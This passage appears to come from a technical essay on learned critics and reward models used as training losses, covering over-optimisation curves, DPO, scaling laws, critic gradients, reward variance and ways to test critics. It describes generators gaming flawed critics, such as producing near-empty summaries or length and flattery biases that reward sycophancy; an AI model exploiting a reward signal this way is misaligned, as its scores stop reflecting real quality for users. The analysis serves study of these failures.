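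A critic's score is close to arbitrary on kinds of output missing from its training data. Pang and colleagues trained a third Sudoku critic only on grids ending in 1. It wrongly accepted 1 in 1,000 invalid grids ending in 1, but 659 in 1,000 invalid grids with other endings, and fewer than 10% of the tuned generator's grids were valid. In a summarisation experiment, the critic judged whether a summary was faithful to its source articles, and the shortest summary in its training data had seven tokens (words or parts of words). More than 90% of the tuned generator's summaries were one or two tokens long, so they contained almost nothing that could be unfaithful.

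Critics that score chatbot answers have several such shortcuts at once. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that they rely on length, flattery and expressed confidence, which correlate with one another, so penalising one can push the generator towards another. The problem may also come from the raters. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses how raters who favour answers that agree with them can train a critic to reward agreement, which optimisation then amplifies. If true quality means factual correctness, such a critic can predict its raters' judgements perfectly and still misjudge quality.

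Extra data of the same kind cannot correct a critic that lacks a necessary input, as MotionCritic lacked the requested action.

### Measuring the rise and fall

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), researchers tuned summarisation models against one critic to different degrees, then asked people to compare the results with reference summaries. The summaries improved with light tuning but got worse with heavier tuning. People liked the heavily tuned summaries less than the critic predicted, and eventually the critic's scores were negatively correlated with human preference. A later version of the critic was also biased towards longer summaries. When people edited a summary to make it better and shorter, the critic scored the edited version higher 62.6% of the time, while a separate group of people preferred it 76.4% of the time.

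Tracing a whole curve this way takes many ratings, so Gao and colleagues replaced the raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its score as true quality. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained critics of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of those pairs. They then optimised a language model's output against each critic, by best-of-$n$ or by reinforcement learning with PPO, and recorded the gold score throughout.

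They expressed the gold score as a function of $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the square root of the KL divergence from the original generator. With the starting score set to zero, the curves that fitted were

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

for best-of-$n$ and reinforcement learning respectively, each with its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The best-of-$n$ curve is a parabola, like the quality curve in the extrapolation example. Gao and colleagues chose it from data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and then confirmed its predictions up to $n = 60{,}000$. The reinforcement-learning curve cannot be right close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

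For best-of-$n$, the KL divergence follows directly from the number of samples:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

If $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta = 1.5$, where the KL divergence is 2.25 and $n$ is about 25. The gain there is 0.45, compared with 0.40 at $n = 6$. At $d = 3$, or about 22,000 samples, the gain is back to zero, so the selected answer is no better than a single random one. With reinforcement learning, the peak is at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and the gain returns to zero at $e$ times that value of $d$, so the decline is more gradual.

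These curves average many questions, and the curves for single questions are much more erratic. For "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer the critic scored highest out of 10 was "A sponge", with a critic score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The highest out of 100 was a sentence about tornadoes, which scored 0.90 with the critic and −0.34 with the gold model. The highest out of 30,000 described a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55, slightly above the sponge's.

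Gao and colleagues attribute the gap between the critic's initial slope and $\alpha$ to noise, and most of $\beta$ to extrapolation. In line with this, larger critics had a smaller $\beta$. More data also helped, but critics trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times did not improve the gold score, but training on 8,000 different comparisons did. A larger generator started from a higher gold score and gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

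At any given KL divergence, a generator trained with the KL penalty had a higher critic score than one trained without it, but no higher gold score. The penalty only made training settle at a smaller divergence, which had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. PPO also limits how far the generator moves from a recent version of itself, much like the KL term in the MotionCritic experiment. That limit seemed to cause less over-optimisation than the explicit penalty, and the researchers could not explain why.

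KL divergence also can't be used to compare the amount of optimisation between methods. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ for the same improvement. The two methods looked much more alike when plotted against the critic's score, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

The reinforcement-learning formula also gives a rough estimate of how much retraining the critic could help. If training covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, each with a fresh critic, and the coefficients stay the same, the gain increases by $\beta d \log k$. At the distance where the gain from a single critic would peak, four rounds would give about 2.4 times as much. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, and it must fail for very large $k$.

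The gold model makes the measurements affordable, but its score is correct by definition, so it leaves out the mistakes a real rater can make about what makes an answer good. The gold model and the critics also share an architecture, so they may share weaknesses that a human rater would notice.

### Over-optimisation without a separate critic

Some methods tune a language model on human choices without training a critic first. The best known is direct preference optimisation, or DPO. It uses the Bradley-Terry loss, but in place of the critic's score it puts a quantity computed from the language model itself:

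$$\beta \log \frac{p_{\text{tuned}}(x)}{p_{\text{original}}(x)}$$

Here $\beta$ controls how far training can move the model and is unrelated to the coefficient in the curves above. Training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, so the model acts as its own critic.

Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate critic. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tuned summarisation models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters with DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. The win rate, as judged by GPT-4, rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Runs with a loose limit on the divergence peaked a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. The smallest model deteriorated almost at once, while the largest showed little or no decline under IPO.

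Gao's reinforcement-learning curve fitted these win rates with half the error of a parabola in the KL divergence. But a parabola in $d$, the square root of the KL divergence, fitted about as well as Gao's curve, so the fit is not strong evidence for the curve's logarithmic term. For DPO and SLiC, accuracy at predicting human choices was almost unrelated to the win rate.

Rafailov and colleagues explain the decline by noting that the loss does not determine how much probability the model gives to answers missing from the data. For example, a prompt might have three possible answers, A, B and C, and the dataset might contain two choices, one for A over B and one for B over A. If the original model gives A and B equal probability, the DPO loss is lowest whenever the tuned model does too. A model that gives A and B 49.5% each and C 1% therefore has the same loss as one that gives A and B 1% each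 and C 98%, although nobody rated C. In a small simulated task, all three methods moved probability to sequences that were not in the data.

### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the curves depend on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If a critic learns from $M$ comparisons and the tuned generator may move a KL divergence of at most $K$ from the original, the best achievable gain in quality grows roughly as

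$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

The derivation uses a deliberately simple model. It has a fixed stock of possible answers, whose qualities are drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability $p$. Neither the choice of answers to compare nor the original generator's choice among relevant answers depends on quality. Since the qualities are independent, a comparison gives no information about answers outside the compared pairs, whereas a real critic generalises through features that many answers share.

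The proof bounds the gain $\Delta$ in two ways. The first bound uses a standard inequality that limits how much an average can change for a given KL divergence. For normally distributed quality, it gives

$$\Delta \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2} \quad \text{for every } t > 0$$

and choosing the best $t$ turns this into $\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The other bound comes from counting. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to a given prompt. Nothing is known about the rest, so choosing one of them gains nothing on average. The most one can hope for is the best of the $2pM$, and the expected maximum of that many normal values is at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(2pM)}$. The exact bound has $1+2pM$ inside the logarithm.

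Aouad and colleagues show that a gain of this order is possible by comparing every pair in a set of about $\sqrt{2M}$ answers, which reveals their full ranking, and letting the generator choose the highest-ranked relevant one. For large $M$ and $K$, the result is within a factor of about $\sqrt2$ of the upper bound.

Extra data raises the ceiling slowly because the data bound depends on the logarithm of the number of comparisons. With $p = 0.01$ and 100,000 comparisons, the bound is about $3.9\sigma$. Using ten times as many comparisons raises it by only 14%.

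Aouad and colleagues took the true scores from a reward model with 70 billion parameters and used critics with 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion. They increased $M$ from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons per prompt. They then tested every critic on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 answers each, and recorded the highest true score that best-of-$n$ reached for any $n$. For the smallest critic, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt M$ and 57.1% for $M$.

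But plain $\log M$ explained 99.0%, and the two curves are nearly indistinguishable over this range. When the team added random noise that changed a third of the labels, $\log M$ fitted the smallest critic slightly better. The data firmly support slow, roughly logarithmic growth, but the evidence for the square root comes mainly from the larger critics and the theory. A second optimisation method gave similar results. It reweights the same answers by their scores and, like the first, does not retrain the generator.

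The law suggests setting the budget $K$ to about $\log(pM)$. A smaller budget wastes information in the comparisons, while a larger one cannot add to the gain. Aouad and colleagues warn that a larger budget also risks over-optimisation, but that does not follow from their model, because the ideal critic in their proof scores each answer with its expected quality given the data. Optimising harder against that critic never lowers expected quality. Expected quality can fall only if the critic is overconfident about answers on which it has little data.

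The experiments also do not test this choice of budget, because the team used the gold scores to find the best $n$ for each critic. In practice, $p$ is also unknown, so the formula cannot give a value of $K$ on its own. It does suggest how to adjust a budget that already works. With ten times as many comparisons, for example, $K$ can increase by $\log 10$, or about 2.3, which in best-of-$n$ means drawing about ten times as many samples.

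## How the shape of the critic's score steers the generator

A KL budget limits how far tuning can move a generator, but not in which direction. When training backpropagates through the critic, the direction comes from the slope of the critic's score. Ranking tests do not measure that slope. A critic can rank nearly every pair of samples correctly while its slope points the wrong way almost half the time.

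### Two surfaces joined by the chain rule

Tuning involves two surfaces that are easy to confuse: the critic's score over all possible samples, $C(x)$, and the expected score over all settings of the generator's parameters. If the generator is a function $G_\theta$ that turns random noise $z$ into a sample, the expected score is

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_z\big[C(G_\theta(z))\big]$$

Training tries to climb $J$. Backpropagation gets the direction from the slope of $C$ by the chain rule:

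$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_z\left[\left(\frac{\partial G_\theta(z)}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_x C(x)\Big|_{x = G_\theta(z)}\right]$$

The matrix $\partial G_\theta / \partial \theta$ gives the change in the sample for a small change in each parameter. Multiplying the critic's gradient by the transpose of this matrix converts it from a direction in sample space to a direction in parameter space. If the generator cannot move its samples in some direction, the critic's slope in that direction has no effect on the result, however steep it is.

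The score itself does not appear in the formula. D'Oro and Jaśkowski (2020), in *How to Learn a Useful Critic?*, make this point about the critics of reinforcement learning, which predict future reward. Engineers usually train them to get the values right, although the methods in question improve the agent using only the gradients. D'Oro and Jaśkowski prove a bound which, without future rewards, becomes

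$$\|\nabla J_C - \nabla J_Q\| \;\le\; L\;\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla e(x)\|$$

Here $J_C$ is the expected score, $J_Q$ the expected true quality, $e = C - Q$ the critic's error, and $L$ the most a sample can change per unit change in the parameters. The bound depends on the slope of the error, not its size.

They addressed this by training the critic on gradients. On simulated robot-control tasks, this method learned at least as fast as the three methods they compared it with. Training on gradients alone tended to get stuck in degenerate solutions, so they kept the ordinary value error as a second term in the loss. *Black-Box Optimization From Small Offline Datasets via Meta Learning with Synthetic Tasks* (2026) also fits gradients, first on simulated functions and then on a small set of real data. This is harder to do for human taste because raters choose between samples and do not report gradients.

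Their choices carry some information about the slope. The difference between two samples' scores equals the slope added up along a path between them. This is the gradient theorem, which inspired the method in *Locality-aware Surrogates for Gradient-based Black-box Optimization* (2025). Comparing two nearly identical samples therefore constrains the slope at that spot, while comparing two very different samples constrains only its average over a long path. MotionCritic learned from motions that started from separate random noise, so most of its pairs were probably the less informative kind.

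### Small errors with large slopes

Suppose a sample is a single number $x$, its true quality is also $x$, and the critic's score is

$$C(x) = x + 0.01\,\sin(1000x)$$

A critic that scores a sample of true quality $x$ as $x + 0.01\sin(1000x)$ is never off by more than 0.01, and it correctly ranks any two samples whose quality differs by more than 0.02. But the slope of its score is $1 + 10\cos(1000x)$, which ranges from −9 to 11, while the true slope is 1 everywhere. The critic's slope is negative at about 47% of points, where following the gradient makes the sample worse. A sample moved uphill in very small steps stops at the nearest peak, less than 0.0063 from where it started.

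More ratings would hardly help. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a score gap of 0.02 means 50.5% of raters prefer the better sample. Telling this apart from an even split would take around 40,000 ratings of the same pair.

However, the bumps can vanish from the expected score. Suppose the generator's outputs follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.01, and training can change only their mean. The outputs then land on different parts of the bumps, the errors cancel, and $J$ has a slope of almost exactly 1. The bumps only add noise to the gradient. The gradient from one sample is right on average but has a standard deviation of about 7, and reducing that to 0.1 takes a batch of about 5,000 samples.

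A large generator can move different samples in different directions, and its samples have many coordinates. Suppose true quality is the sum of 10,000 coordinates, and the critic's score adds the same small bumps along each one. At a random sample the bumps mostly cancel, leaving a typical error of about 0.7. If every coordinate then moves to its nearest peak, a distance of at most 0.0063, the score rises by about 100 points but true quality rises by only 2. *Robust Control with Gradient Uncertainty* (2025) warns of a similar failure in reinforcement learning, where an agent can exploit spuriously large gradients in its critic and make learning unstable.

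### When accurate scores imply accurate gradients

The Landau–Kolmogorov inequality gives the missing condition. If the critic's error is never larger than $\varepsilon$ and its curvature (second derivative) is never larger than $M$, then

$$|e'(x)|^2 \le 2\,\varepsilon M$$

The proof compares the error at two points, a distance $h$ to either side of $x$. A slope of $e'(x)$ would make the two errors differ by $2h\,e'(x)$, and curvature can reduce this difference by at most $h^2M$. Since neither error exceeds $\varepsilon$,

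$$2h\,|e'(x)| \le 2\varepsilon + h^2 M$$

Dividing by $2h$ and choosing the best distance, $h = \sqrt{2\varepsilon/M}$, gives the inequality.

If the critic's error is at most 0.01 and the error's curvature is at most 1, the critic's slope is off by at most 0.14. If the true slope is 1, the critic's slope lies between 0.86 and 1.14, so it always has the right sign. In the bumpy example, the error's curvature reaches 10,000, so the inequality allows a slope error of up to 14, though the actual maximum is 10. The inequality holds along any straight line, so it also limits the length of the gradient error in any number of dimensions.

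Accurate scores therefore guarantee accurate gradients only if the error is smooth and the scores are accurate throughout the neighbourhood, out to a distance of 0.14 in this example. A good average on a test set does not establish this, because the generator can move to points between and beyond the test samples.

Ordinary training does not enforce smoothness. Kawar, Ganz and Elad (2022), in *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance*, cite a proof by Srinivas and Fleuret that one can alter a classifier's gradients arbitrarily without changing its loss or accuracy. Something similar holds for a critic, because its loss depends only on its scores for a finite set of samples. Adding a function that is zero at each of those samples leaves the loss unchanged, whatever the function's slope there. In practice, a network's architecture and training method favour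 some functions over others, so its gradients are not arbitrary, but the preference data does not ensure that they are correct.

### Steep and shallow directions

Even exact gradients can lead to slow training if the surface is much steeper in some directions than in others. The usual measure is the condition number, which Palenicek, Vogt and colleagues (2025), in *XQC*, define as the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature, ignoring signs. Suppose the loss is

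$$\tfrac12\left(100u^2 + v^2\right)$$

where $u$ and $v$ are the distances from the best setting in two directions. The curvatures are 100 and 1, so the condition number is 100. A gradient step of size $\eta$ multiplies $u$ by $1 - 100\eta$ and $v$ by $1 - \eta$. If $\eta$ is above 0.02, $u$ overshoots by more each time and training diverges. With $\eta = 0.01$, $u$ reaches zero in a single step, but $v$ shrinks by only 1% per step and needs about 460 steps to fall to a hundredth of its starting value. If both curvatures were 1, a single step of size 1 would bring both distances to zero.

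In a short tuning run, this determines which properties of the samples change. After 50 steps, $u$ has long been at zero, while $v$ is still at 60% of its starting value. If the critic's score depends strongly on jitter and weakly on posture, training would therefore fix jitter first, even if raters cared equally about both. If the steepest directions come from the critic's errors, training exploits those errors first.

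The generator can also cause a poor condition number. If the critic's score has a curvature of 1 in both directions, but one parameter moves the sample ten times as far as the other, the curvatures of $J$ are again 100 and 1. Optimisers such as Adam, which adapt the step size for each parameter, reduce the problem but do not remove it.

Palenicek and colleagues compared 12 critic designs on a task where a simulated dog learns to run. Designs with lower condition numbers tended to earn higher rewards. However, these condition numbers describe the curvature of the critic's training loss over its parameters, not $C$ or $J$, and a critic can be easy to train and still have a badly conditioned score over samples.

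### Flat surfaces and reward variance

Policy-gradient methods do not use the critic's gradient, so bumps cannot mislead them in the same way. They can still stall if the expected score is nearly flat. Their direction comes from

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}\Big[\big(C(x) - \bar C\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x)\Big]$$

where $\bar C$ is the generator's current average score. If all samples the generator is likely to produce score about the same, the first factor is close to zero for all of them. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality makes this precise:

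$$\|\nabla_\theta J\| \le \sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(C)}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x)\|^2}$$

In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) call $\mathrm{Var}(C)$ the reward variance. They prove that when it is low for a language model, the curvature of $J$ is low too, so the gradient cannot quickly recover during training. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to $\mathrm{Var}(C)^{-1/3}$, so cutting the variance to a thousandth makes this minimum time ten times as long. The bound applies to increases in either the critic's score or true quality.

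Reward variance and accuracy are separate properties. A critic might give gibberish a score of −1, an acceptable answer 0.99 and an excellent answer 1. Its ranking is perfect, but a generator that no longer produces gibberish gets almost no signal from it. Razin and colleagues prove that training against a perfectly accurate critic can take arbitrarily longer to raise true quality than training against one that ranks almost every pair wrongly. The inaccurate critic in their proof gives one good answer a much higher score than the rest, so the generator quickly learns to produce that answer. The proof covers only a simplified generator with a separate parameter for each possible answer.

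In their experiments, another reward model supplied the true reward. They trained five critics on different mixtures of pairs. Between 0% and 100% of the prompts in each mixture had answers from the generator, and the rest had answers from a standard dataset. They made a sixth critic by compressing the true reward, which kept its ranking but brought the scores closer together. They normalised the scores to the same scale, then tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter language model against each critic and against the true reward.

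| Critic | Reward variance | Accuracy on the generator's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% generator's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed true reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed reward raised true quality considerably more slowly than less accurate critics did. For the first couple of passes over the data, one learned critic worked better than the true reward. With longer training, true quality levelled off sooner under a learned critic and could fall. High variance therefore speeds up improvement but does not protect against over-optimisation.

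After one pass, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward. Accuracy correlated negatively with that gain, at −0.28 when measured on the generator's answers and −0.51 on the dataset's answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Razin and colleagues report only rank correlations that are multiples of 1/35, which implies that they used just six critics. The rank correlation between variance and true reward was 0.71, and chance alone would produce a value at least that high about 7% of the time. Ranking the five trained critics by variance also gives the same order as ranking them by accuracy on the generator's answers, so comparing them cannot show which of the two matters. The case for variance depends mainly on the compressed reward, which the team built to have low variance,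 and on the early results for the true reward.

A second experiment used four public reward models as critics for several language models. The best critic depended on the language model, because reward variance depends on which answers the language model is likely to produce. One critic had the highest reward variance for every language model and produced the largest rise in its own score, but it was inaccurate, so true quality did not rise correspondingly.

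Multiplying every score by 10 multiplies the variance by 100, but it also increases the noise in a gradient estimated from samples. In preliminary tests, scaling the scores did not change the trends.

#### Variance during training

With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, a generator that succeeds with probability $p$ has a reward variance of $p(1-p)$. *Prompt replay* (2026) notes that this variance is highest at $p = 0.5$ and zero when the generator always succeeds or always fails. At a 1% success rate, the variance is about 1/25 of its value at 50%. *MMR1* (2025) proves that expected improvement is at least proportional to reward variance, and uses this result to justify training on prompts with high variance.

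But the variance at the start does not determine the speed of a whole run. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) analyses a case in which the reward with the higher starting variance trains the generator more slowly. Suppose a generator gives a bad answer 80% of the time, a mediocre one 19% and an excellent one 1%, with true rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1. The reward variance starts at 0.046. Training on the true reward mostly makes the mediocre answer more common, because it is better than average and easy to find. Once the generator gives it 99% of the time and the other two 0.5% each, the variance has fallen to 0.0025, and progress towards the excellent answer is very slow.

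If a critic wrongly gives the mediocre answer a score of 0, its scores start with a variance of only 0.0099. But the generator then avoids the detour through the mediocre answer, and the excellent answer becomes common several times sooner. An error in the critic can therefore speed up training, although if training stops early, a generator that has learned to give the mediocre answer might be preferable.

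#### Generators with continuous output

Low reward variance does not always mean a flat surface. The Cauchy–Schwarz bound also contains $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta$, and the proof by Razin and colleagues uses the way language models compute probabilities to bound that factor. In a generator of images or motion, the factor can be very large. Suppose a generator's output is normal with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, and the score is $C(x) = x$. The reward variance $s^2$ can be arbitrarily small, but the slope of $J$ with respect to $\mu$ is always 1. When such a generator is tuned by backpropagation, the size of the critic's gradient is a more direct test of flatness than the variance of its scores.

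### Gradients that people can recognise

The failure in the bumpy example resembles the vulnerability of image classifiers to adversarial examples, which are inputs with tiny, often invisible changes that make a network confidently wrong. An attacker usually finds these changes by following the network's gradient with respect to the image. Tuning a generator by backpropagation follows the same kind of gradient, but adjusts the generator's parameters instead of the pixels.

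*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) explains how such weaknesses can arise without any mistake in the data. In its model, each input belongs to one of two classes. One feature agrees with the class 95% of the time, and many others are each very slightly correlated with it. If there are 10,000 of these weak features, each with a mean of 0.03 in one class and −0.03 in the other and a standard deviation of 1, averaging them gives the correct class 99.87% of the time. But shifting each by 0.06 towards the other class, a change far smaller than its natural variation, cuts the accuracy to 0.13%.

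The classifier is right to use the weak features on ordinary data, where they are evidence of the class, but changing them does not change the class. Similarly, a critic can correctly learn that fine texture tends to accompany good images, and its gradient will then push the generator to add texture that does not improve quality.

The standard defence is adversarial training. Each training step searches within a small distance of every training image for the change that most increases the loss, then trains the network on the altered image. Tsipras and colleagues compared the gradients of networks trained with and without this method. The ordinary networks' gradients looked like noise, whereas the robust networks' gradients followed edges and other features that people notice. Larger changes along an ordinary network's gradient produced a noisy version of the original image, but larger changes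 along a robust network's gradient often produced something that looked like another class.

*Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (Santurkar, Tsipras and Tran, 2019) uses the recognisable gradients of one robust classifier to generate images, fill in missing parts and increase resolution by maximising the classifier's class scores. *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (Kaur, Cohen and Lipton, 2019) finds recognisable gradients in networks made robust by randomised smoothing, so the effect does not depend on adversarial training. Conversely, *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?* (Ganz, Kawar and Elad, 2022) finds that training classifiers to have recognisable gradients makes them more robust to attack.

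Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, offer an explanation. Natural images fill only a thin, curved region of the space of all possible images, known as the data manifold. At any image, one can split the gradient into a part along the manifold, which leads to other natural images, and a part that leads off it:

$$\|\nabla f\|^2 = \|\nabla^{\text{on}} f\|^2 + \|\nabla^{\text{off}} f\|^2$$

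To tell images apart, a classifier needs to be sensitive to changes along the image manifold, but not to changes off it. If training penalises total sensitivity, the easiest way to reduce it is to shrink the off-manifold part. Experiments on classifiers trained on small photographs showed this pattern. With little or no regularisation, the networks were more sensitive to changes off the manifold than along it. As regularisation increased, the off-manifold sensitivity fell first, and the gradients came to resemble those of a diffusion model, which point towards more probable images.

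By the chain rule, the generator itself should give some protection against the off-manifold part of the critic's gradient. While the generator's samples stay on the manifold, small parameter changes mostly move them along it, so that part of the gradient has little effect on the parameters. This protection weakens if tuning lets small parameter changes move samples off the manifold.

Kawar and colleagues tested whether better gradients lead to better images. They used classifier guidance, which leaves the generator's parameters unchanged and adds the classifier's gradient at each denoising step to push the image towards a requested class. They compared an ordinary classifier with an adversarially trained, or robust, one on the same diffusion model. Without guidance, FID was 5.91. The ordinary classifier lowered it to 2.97 and the robust one to 2.85. In a survey covering 200 pairs of images,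 respondents preferred the robust classifier's image in 40.4% of 5,018 answers and the ordinary one's in 32.4%, and expressed no preference in the rest. The robust classifier's images were somewhat less varied.

The benefit is modest, and most of the improvement in FID came from the ordinary classifier with its noisy gradients. But Kawar and colleagues cite an earlier suggestion that guidance by an ordinary classifier resembles an adversarial attack on Inception, the network used to compute FID, which would improve FID without necessarily improving the images. Robust classifiers are still used for guidance, for example in *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026). All these networks recognise object classes, whereas a critic of quality has to judge finer differences, so the results may not fully carry over.

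### When a critic should be sharp

Smoothness also has a drawback, because people's judgements can change abruptly. If a hand just touching a leg moves slightly inside it, the pose goes from looking fine to looking broken, although the joint rotations barely change. A critic whose score cannot change sharply in response to such a flaw evaluates motion poorly.

Limiting a critic's curvature can keep its score from reflecting a sharp drop in quality. Suppose true quality is level, drops by one point over a distance of 0.1, and is then level again. Any function with that shape must have a curvature of at least 400 somewhere. If a critic's curvature is at most 1 and its score starts out level, the score can fall by only 0.005 over the same distance, which is 0.5% of the true drop.

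Allowing the critic a curvature of 400 everywhere brings back the problem of bumps. The error is the difference between the critic's score and true quality, each of which could have a curvature of up to 400, so the error's curvature could reach 800. Even with scores accurate to 0.01, the inequality then permits a slope error of 4. An error of that size does little harm at the drop, where the true slope averages 10, but it can reverse the gradient wherever quality changes slowly. The critic needs high curvature only where people's judgements of quality change sharply.

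Work on classifiers shows the same trade-off. Srinivas and colleagues found that strong regularisation eventually reduced sensitivity along the manifold too, at which point accuracy fell steeply and the gradients became less recognisable. In the extreme case, as Rosca and colleagues point out, a constant function is very smooth but not very useful. Tsipras and colleagues prove that in their two-class model, any classifier with at least 99% ordinary accuracy has at most 19% accuracy under attack, while a classifier that relies only on the single strong feature gets 95% on both.

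A less accurate discriminator can sometimes train the generator better. If a GAN's real and generated samples do not overlap at all, the exact ratio of their probabilities jumps from zero to infinity, and its gradient gives the generator no direction. A smooth network that only approximates the ratio slopes gently from one group to the other, so its gradient points the generator toward the real samples. Training the discriminator further can bring it closer to the exact ratio and make the generator's training worse.

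Choosing a critic by ranking accuracy alone therefore favours one whose score changes sharply, whether or not human judgement changes as sharply. A smoother critic may be the better training loss even if it is a few points less accurate on subtle flaws.

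## Testing a critic before using it as a loss

A single accuracy figure measures only how well a critic ranks existing samples, so it cannot show whether the critic will work as a loss. Before tuning a generator, one can also check how the score responds to small changes, what happens when an optimiser raises it directly, and how consistent its gradients are.

### Ranking another generator's samples

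A good test uses samples from a generator that contributed nothing to the critic's training data, ideally the generator to be tuned. People compare pairs of samples made for the same request, and the critic's accuracy is how often it gives the higher score to the sample they prefer. With 400 independent comparisons, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of 2 percentage points. Pairing samples from different requests can inflate the accuracy, because the critic may pick the preferred sample just by detecting which request was easier.

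A bad result is a large drop from the critic's accuracy on familiar samples. *Do Underwater Image Quality Metrics Agree with Human Perception?* (Singh, Rajput and Vishwakarma, 2026) compared 73 quality metrics with human opinions of enhanced underwater photographs, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for full agreement. Five learned metrics reached 0.60 to 0.92 on their own training data but at most 0.31 on other labs' data. A kappa of 0.31 means ranking roughly two pairs in three correctly. Ordinary overfitting does not fully explain the drop, because four of the five had learned from one lab's ratings and still reached 0.58 to 0.65 on a second dataset from that lab.

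A critic that passes this test can still be a poor loss. In *The Unanticipated Asymmetry Between Perceptual Optimization and Assessment*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) built six measures that compare an image with its original using the internal features of a neural network. Five used pre-trained vision networks, and the sixth used one of these, VGG-16, with random weights. The team checked each measure against human ratings on four datasets, then used it as a loss for SwinIR, a network that enlarges small photographs. They estimated the quality of the results by averaging four other learned metrics on a scale from 1 to 100.

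| Network inside the measure | Rank correlation with ratings | Quality with the measure as the only loss | Quality with pixel and adversarial losses added |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.853 | 59.37 | 62.09 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.810 | 54.37 | 62.53 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.774 | 56.53 | 61.11 |
| Swin-T | 0.750 | 57.85 | 62.05 |
| CLIP-ViT | 0.701 | 42.04 | 60.79 |
| VGG-16, random weights | 0.638 | 57.99 | 57.86 |

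Across the six measures, the rank correlation between agreement with raters and the quality of the resulting photographs was only 0.20. The random network agreed least with the ratings but was the second-best loss when used alone. CLIP-ViT agreed with them more, but training with it produced photographs that scored well below the 51.98 reached by training on pixel error alone.

The last column adds a pixel loss and a GAN-style discriminator. Its averages have a rank correlation of 0.89 with those in the first column, compared with 0.31 without the pixel loss. The five pre-trained networks end up within 2 points of one another. Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training further weakens the link between assessment and optimisation, but the safer conclusion is that a discriminator makes the choice among reasonable measures less important. The study covers only one image network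 and uses learned metrics instead of human judges.

In an earlier study, *Comparison of Full-Reference Image Quality Models for Optimization of Image Processing Systems*, Ding, Ma and colleagues (2020) trained a network with each of 11 measures on each of four tasks: removing noise, removing blur, enlarging images and compressing them. Twenty-five people then compared the results in pairs. Many measures that predict ratings well did worse than the simplest measure in the set, the average absolute difference between pixels. MS-SSIM predicts ratings far better than pixel difference does, but it gave no significant improvement on any task.

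On TID2013, a standard set of rated images, VSI had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the ratings, compared with 0.67 for LPIPS. But LPIPS gave better images than VSI in three of the four tasks when used as a loss. VSI relies heavily on the strength of local edges, and networks trained on it produced ripples around edges, a flaw that this kind of measure barely penalises.

Those measures all need the original image, but critics that score a sample on its own can fail in the same way. *Can No-Reference Quality-Assessment Methods Serve as Perceptual Losses for Super-Resolution?* (Kashkarov, Chistov and colleagues, 2024) found that optimising directly for such critics' scores produced artifacts in enlarged video, though a special training procedure could reduce them. *Augmenting Perceptual Super Resolution via Image Quality Predictors* (2025) reports state-of-the-art perceptual quality from combining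 critic-based sampling with regularised optimisation. A critic can therefore be useful in training even if optimising its score without constraints fails.

### Perturbing good samples

The next test is to add random noise of increasing size to samples that people consider good. The measurements at each noise level are how often the critic scores the noisy version below the original, and the typical change in score divided by the size of the noise.

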